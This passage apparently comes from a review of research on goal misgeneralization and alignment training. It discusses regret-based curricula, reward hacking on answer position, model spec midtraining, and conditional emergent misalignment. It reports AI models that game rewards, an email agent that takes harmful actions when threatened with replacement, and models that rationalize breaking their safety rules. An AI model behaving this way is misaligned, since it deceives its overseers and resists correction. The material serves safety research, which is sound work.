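The other alternative, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels, for instance by moving walls or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could produce many variants of a rare distinguishing level only once it had one stored.

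| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Replay and editing both worked in the corner game when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some versions worked with fewer. The strongest version, editing with exact values for regret, was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Editing created many more distinguishing levels from the few drawn at that share. A rough count from the training settings puts those few at about 16 out of 1.6 million new levels in a run of one of the cheese games.

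When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, replay had none to repeat. Editing also failed if the edits preserved the type of level, or if they created distinguishing levels only as often as the training mix did, which was never. When edits could move the cheese anywhere or freely change the numbers of keys and chests, the store filled with distinguishing levels, which could prevent goal misgeneralization even though the training mix had none. These edits amount to data augmentation guided by regret.

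Longer training was only a partial substitute for these methods. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the training levels in the dish game, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy goal after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results that most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The thresholds also depend on how conspicuous the proxy is. In the dish game, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input encoded each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. The 1% and 10% figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many examples a language model needs.

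In another test, the distinguishing levels only had cheese within a region near the corner. Agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while those trained the ordinary way did poorly whatever the size of the region. Even fairly robust agents failed at some individual cheese positions.

### When the regret estimates are poor

The exact regret values came from a program that solved each level. For keys and chests, it compared 21,600 orders of collecting them. Without such a program, the methods estimated regret as the highest return the agent had achieved on a level minus its current average return there.

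This regret estimate can miss misgeneralized goals. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3, but the agent wastes time on keys and has never earned more than 1. If it still earns 1, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The level then looks solved and drops out of the store.

In the keys and chests game, chests were rare, so an agent was unlikely to get a high return on a distinguishing level by chance. Editing with the estimated values did worse in this game than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that editing's greater flexibility became a disadvantage because it let the bad estimates distort training more than replay did.

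A language model would face the same difficulty, since no program can calculate the best possible response to an open-ended request. If the assistant has sent the fraudulent email on every attempt, its best result equals its usual one, so the estimate does not reveal the problem. Developers would need to get the best result from another source, such as a person or a different model that handles the request properly.

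### Building the situation and rewarding it correctly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once developers find distinguishing situations, they can train AI systems in them. This is reasonable for mazes and many tool-use tasks, which developers can simulate, but less so for decisions with catastrophic consequences, which RiskAverseOOD could imitate only in text. If every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest other approaches, such as agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert.

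They also assume that the reward is right in the distinguishing situations, though they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in rare cases. Some proxy goals pose a more basic problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe.

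In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. The system may learn to report its best guess, or it may learn to give the answer its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators are right about everything they check in training, both goals earn the same reward.

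This proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior only when the evaluators are wrong. If training includes no such situations, there are none to upweight, and if it does include some, giving them more weight makes the problem worse because the reward in them favors the proxy. An adversary that looks for high-regret situations doesn't help either, because it calculates regret from the same mistaken reward.

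Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. This doesn't mean that honesty is unlikely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal computations. Developers can also sometimes make a hidden fact observable, just as astronomers had to infer Neptune's position until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact of interest directly.

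### Answer position as a proxy

A language model can learn a proxy as simple as the position of an answer. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train ten models on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A in one version and varied in position in a control version, and every reward was correct in both.

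On new questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time after the first kind of training and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. After the control training, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama-3.1-8B also fell to 31% accuracy. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite receiving the same ambiguous reward.

Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of \$2 (option D) but answered A (\$3). The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini judged that a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but its final choice was wrong. The last column shows this rate after 200 more training steps with shuffled options.

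| Model | Shuffled options | Always A | Always A, then shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which compared only the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave lower rates, such as 19% for Qwen2.5-3B after the "always A" training, but showed the same rise in the most affected models.

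Reweighting the "always A" questions could not have favored solving the problems over always choosing A, because both strategies earn full reward on every question. If even a few questions had correct answers in other positions, giving those questions more weight would have penalized the shortcut. Shuffling the options, a form of data augmentation, is easier still, but developers must first notice that position is a possible proxy. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem, since all of them are correct.

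Adding the missing examples later did not always fix the problem. After this further training, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of a small set of general knowledge questions. The researchers also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Before the further training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. Afterward, it still chose killing in 70% of samples when it was option A. This test used a single prompt, and most larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

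### Identical data, different values

If fine-tuning data fit two goals equally well, developers can try to influence which one the model learns by changing what they train it on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) add a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, they train the model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a text that describes how it should behave and why.

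An experiment with preferences about cheese demonstrated the effect. Two copies of Llama 3.1-8B learned from the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

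Reweighting the cheese conversations could not have produced this difference, because they all fit both values. To separate the values through fine-tuning, developers would need an example in which the two conflict, such as a choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap French one. The documents instead changed the starting point of fine-tuning.

The method also worked on a more serious problem, harmful actions by an email agent that learns its company may replace it. In tests, training on the documents and then fine-tuning on simple conversations lowered the rate of these actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, fine-tuning alone did about as well on Qwen3-32B, where both approaches brought the rate close to zero.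 *Teaching Claude Why* reports a similar benefit from documents.

The content of the spec also mattered. A rules-only spec led Qwen2.5-32B to justify harmful actions by reinterpreting its safety rules in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules lowered this to 2%, and adding the same length of more detailed rules instead lowered it to 12%.

### How little contrary data it takes

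In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested a model on assigning ships to trade routes. The model can either follow a charter of seven rules or pick the cheapest ship to maximize profit. GLM-4.5-Air read 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives, then learned from 8,192 examples in which both led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers also found that a few conflicting examples can erase this effect.

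The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, making 2% of the examples favor the charter lowered profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. Asking the models about the charter did not reveal the change, because the two charter-trained models knew and endorsed it about equally often.

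Here 2% of the examples were enough to corrupt the goal, the same as the share of levels that corrected it in CoinRun. Reweighting can affect the outcome because these examples are in the data. If developers could find all 164, they could give them a weight of zero and leave only the ambiguous ones. Worst-case training, however, could have the opposite effect. A model that follows the charter has a high loss on the examples that contradict it, so DRO over individual examples would give those more weight.

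Documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example favored the charter, but together they demonstrated only five of its seven rules. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. Part of this gain came from demonstrations of those two rules in the documents, and the gain shrank when the researchers replaced the demonstrations with general descriptions.

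The advantage from reading about the charter also depended on the kind of training. In a model that answered without written reasoning, it fell from 34% to 8% when Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning. They caution that their methods may differ from those of leading AI companies.

### Remedies that leave bad behavior tied to a context

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A common remedy is to mix good examples into the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model trained this way can still behave badly on prompts that resemble the bad training data.

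In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. In ordinary tests, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When prompted to format its answers like Python code, the model gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rate was still 22.3%.

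Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% comes close to a direct test of reweighting, because it makes each good example count 36 times as much relative to each bad one. Yet misalignment in the coding context fell by less than three points. The good examples were conversations and the bad ones were code, so there were no examples of good behavior in a coding context to give more weight. Developers could remove the cause by giving the insecure code zero weight, if they could identify it. Otherwise, they would need to add good examples that look like the bad ones.

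The same thing happened when the two kinds of data were more alike. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which contained poison, and the poisoned recipes were exactly the ones with fish. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The training data lacked distinguishing examples, which in this case would have been safe fish recipes.

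Training on good conversations afterward worked better. After 10,000 of them, 0.41% of answers in the coding context were misaligned, about ten times the near-zero rate in ordinary tests.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that makes the behavior seem acceptable, then omits it when people use the model. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. After training, most of the models never or hardly ever gave their name as Hitler without the instruction, but they did so almost every time with it. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made them give his name.

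Giving the harmless examples more weight would not have shown the models how to behave when such an instruction is present. Changing the form of the training data helped more. When GPT-4.1 trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, its misalignment rate under the original instruction was 21.6% if another model had written the answers and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

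In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. They taught a small model two ways of responding, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and lowered it on the B questions from 40% to zero, because training had selected Alice.

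If the only choices are Alice and Bob, no weighting of A and B questions gives good results on both. Putting more weight on B questions selects Bob. Training has to produce a third way of responding, which requires the model to try answering both kinds of question. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it arises naturally.

Other standard training choices have a limited effect on how far bad behavior spreads. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured unsafe advice in others. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large parameters reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behavior. Updating only the last few layers, however, reduced the spread for the same amount of unsafe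 medical advice. The researchers did not vary the weights of individual examples.

For the assistant, the most relevant context is tool use. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. The training removed the misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests. Giving the chat examples more weight would have corrected little, because the models already behaved well in chat. The developers would have needed safety examples from agentic tasks.
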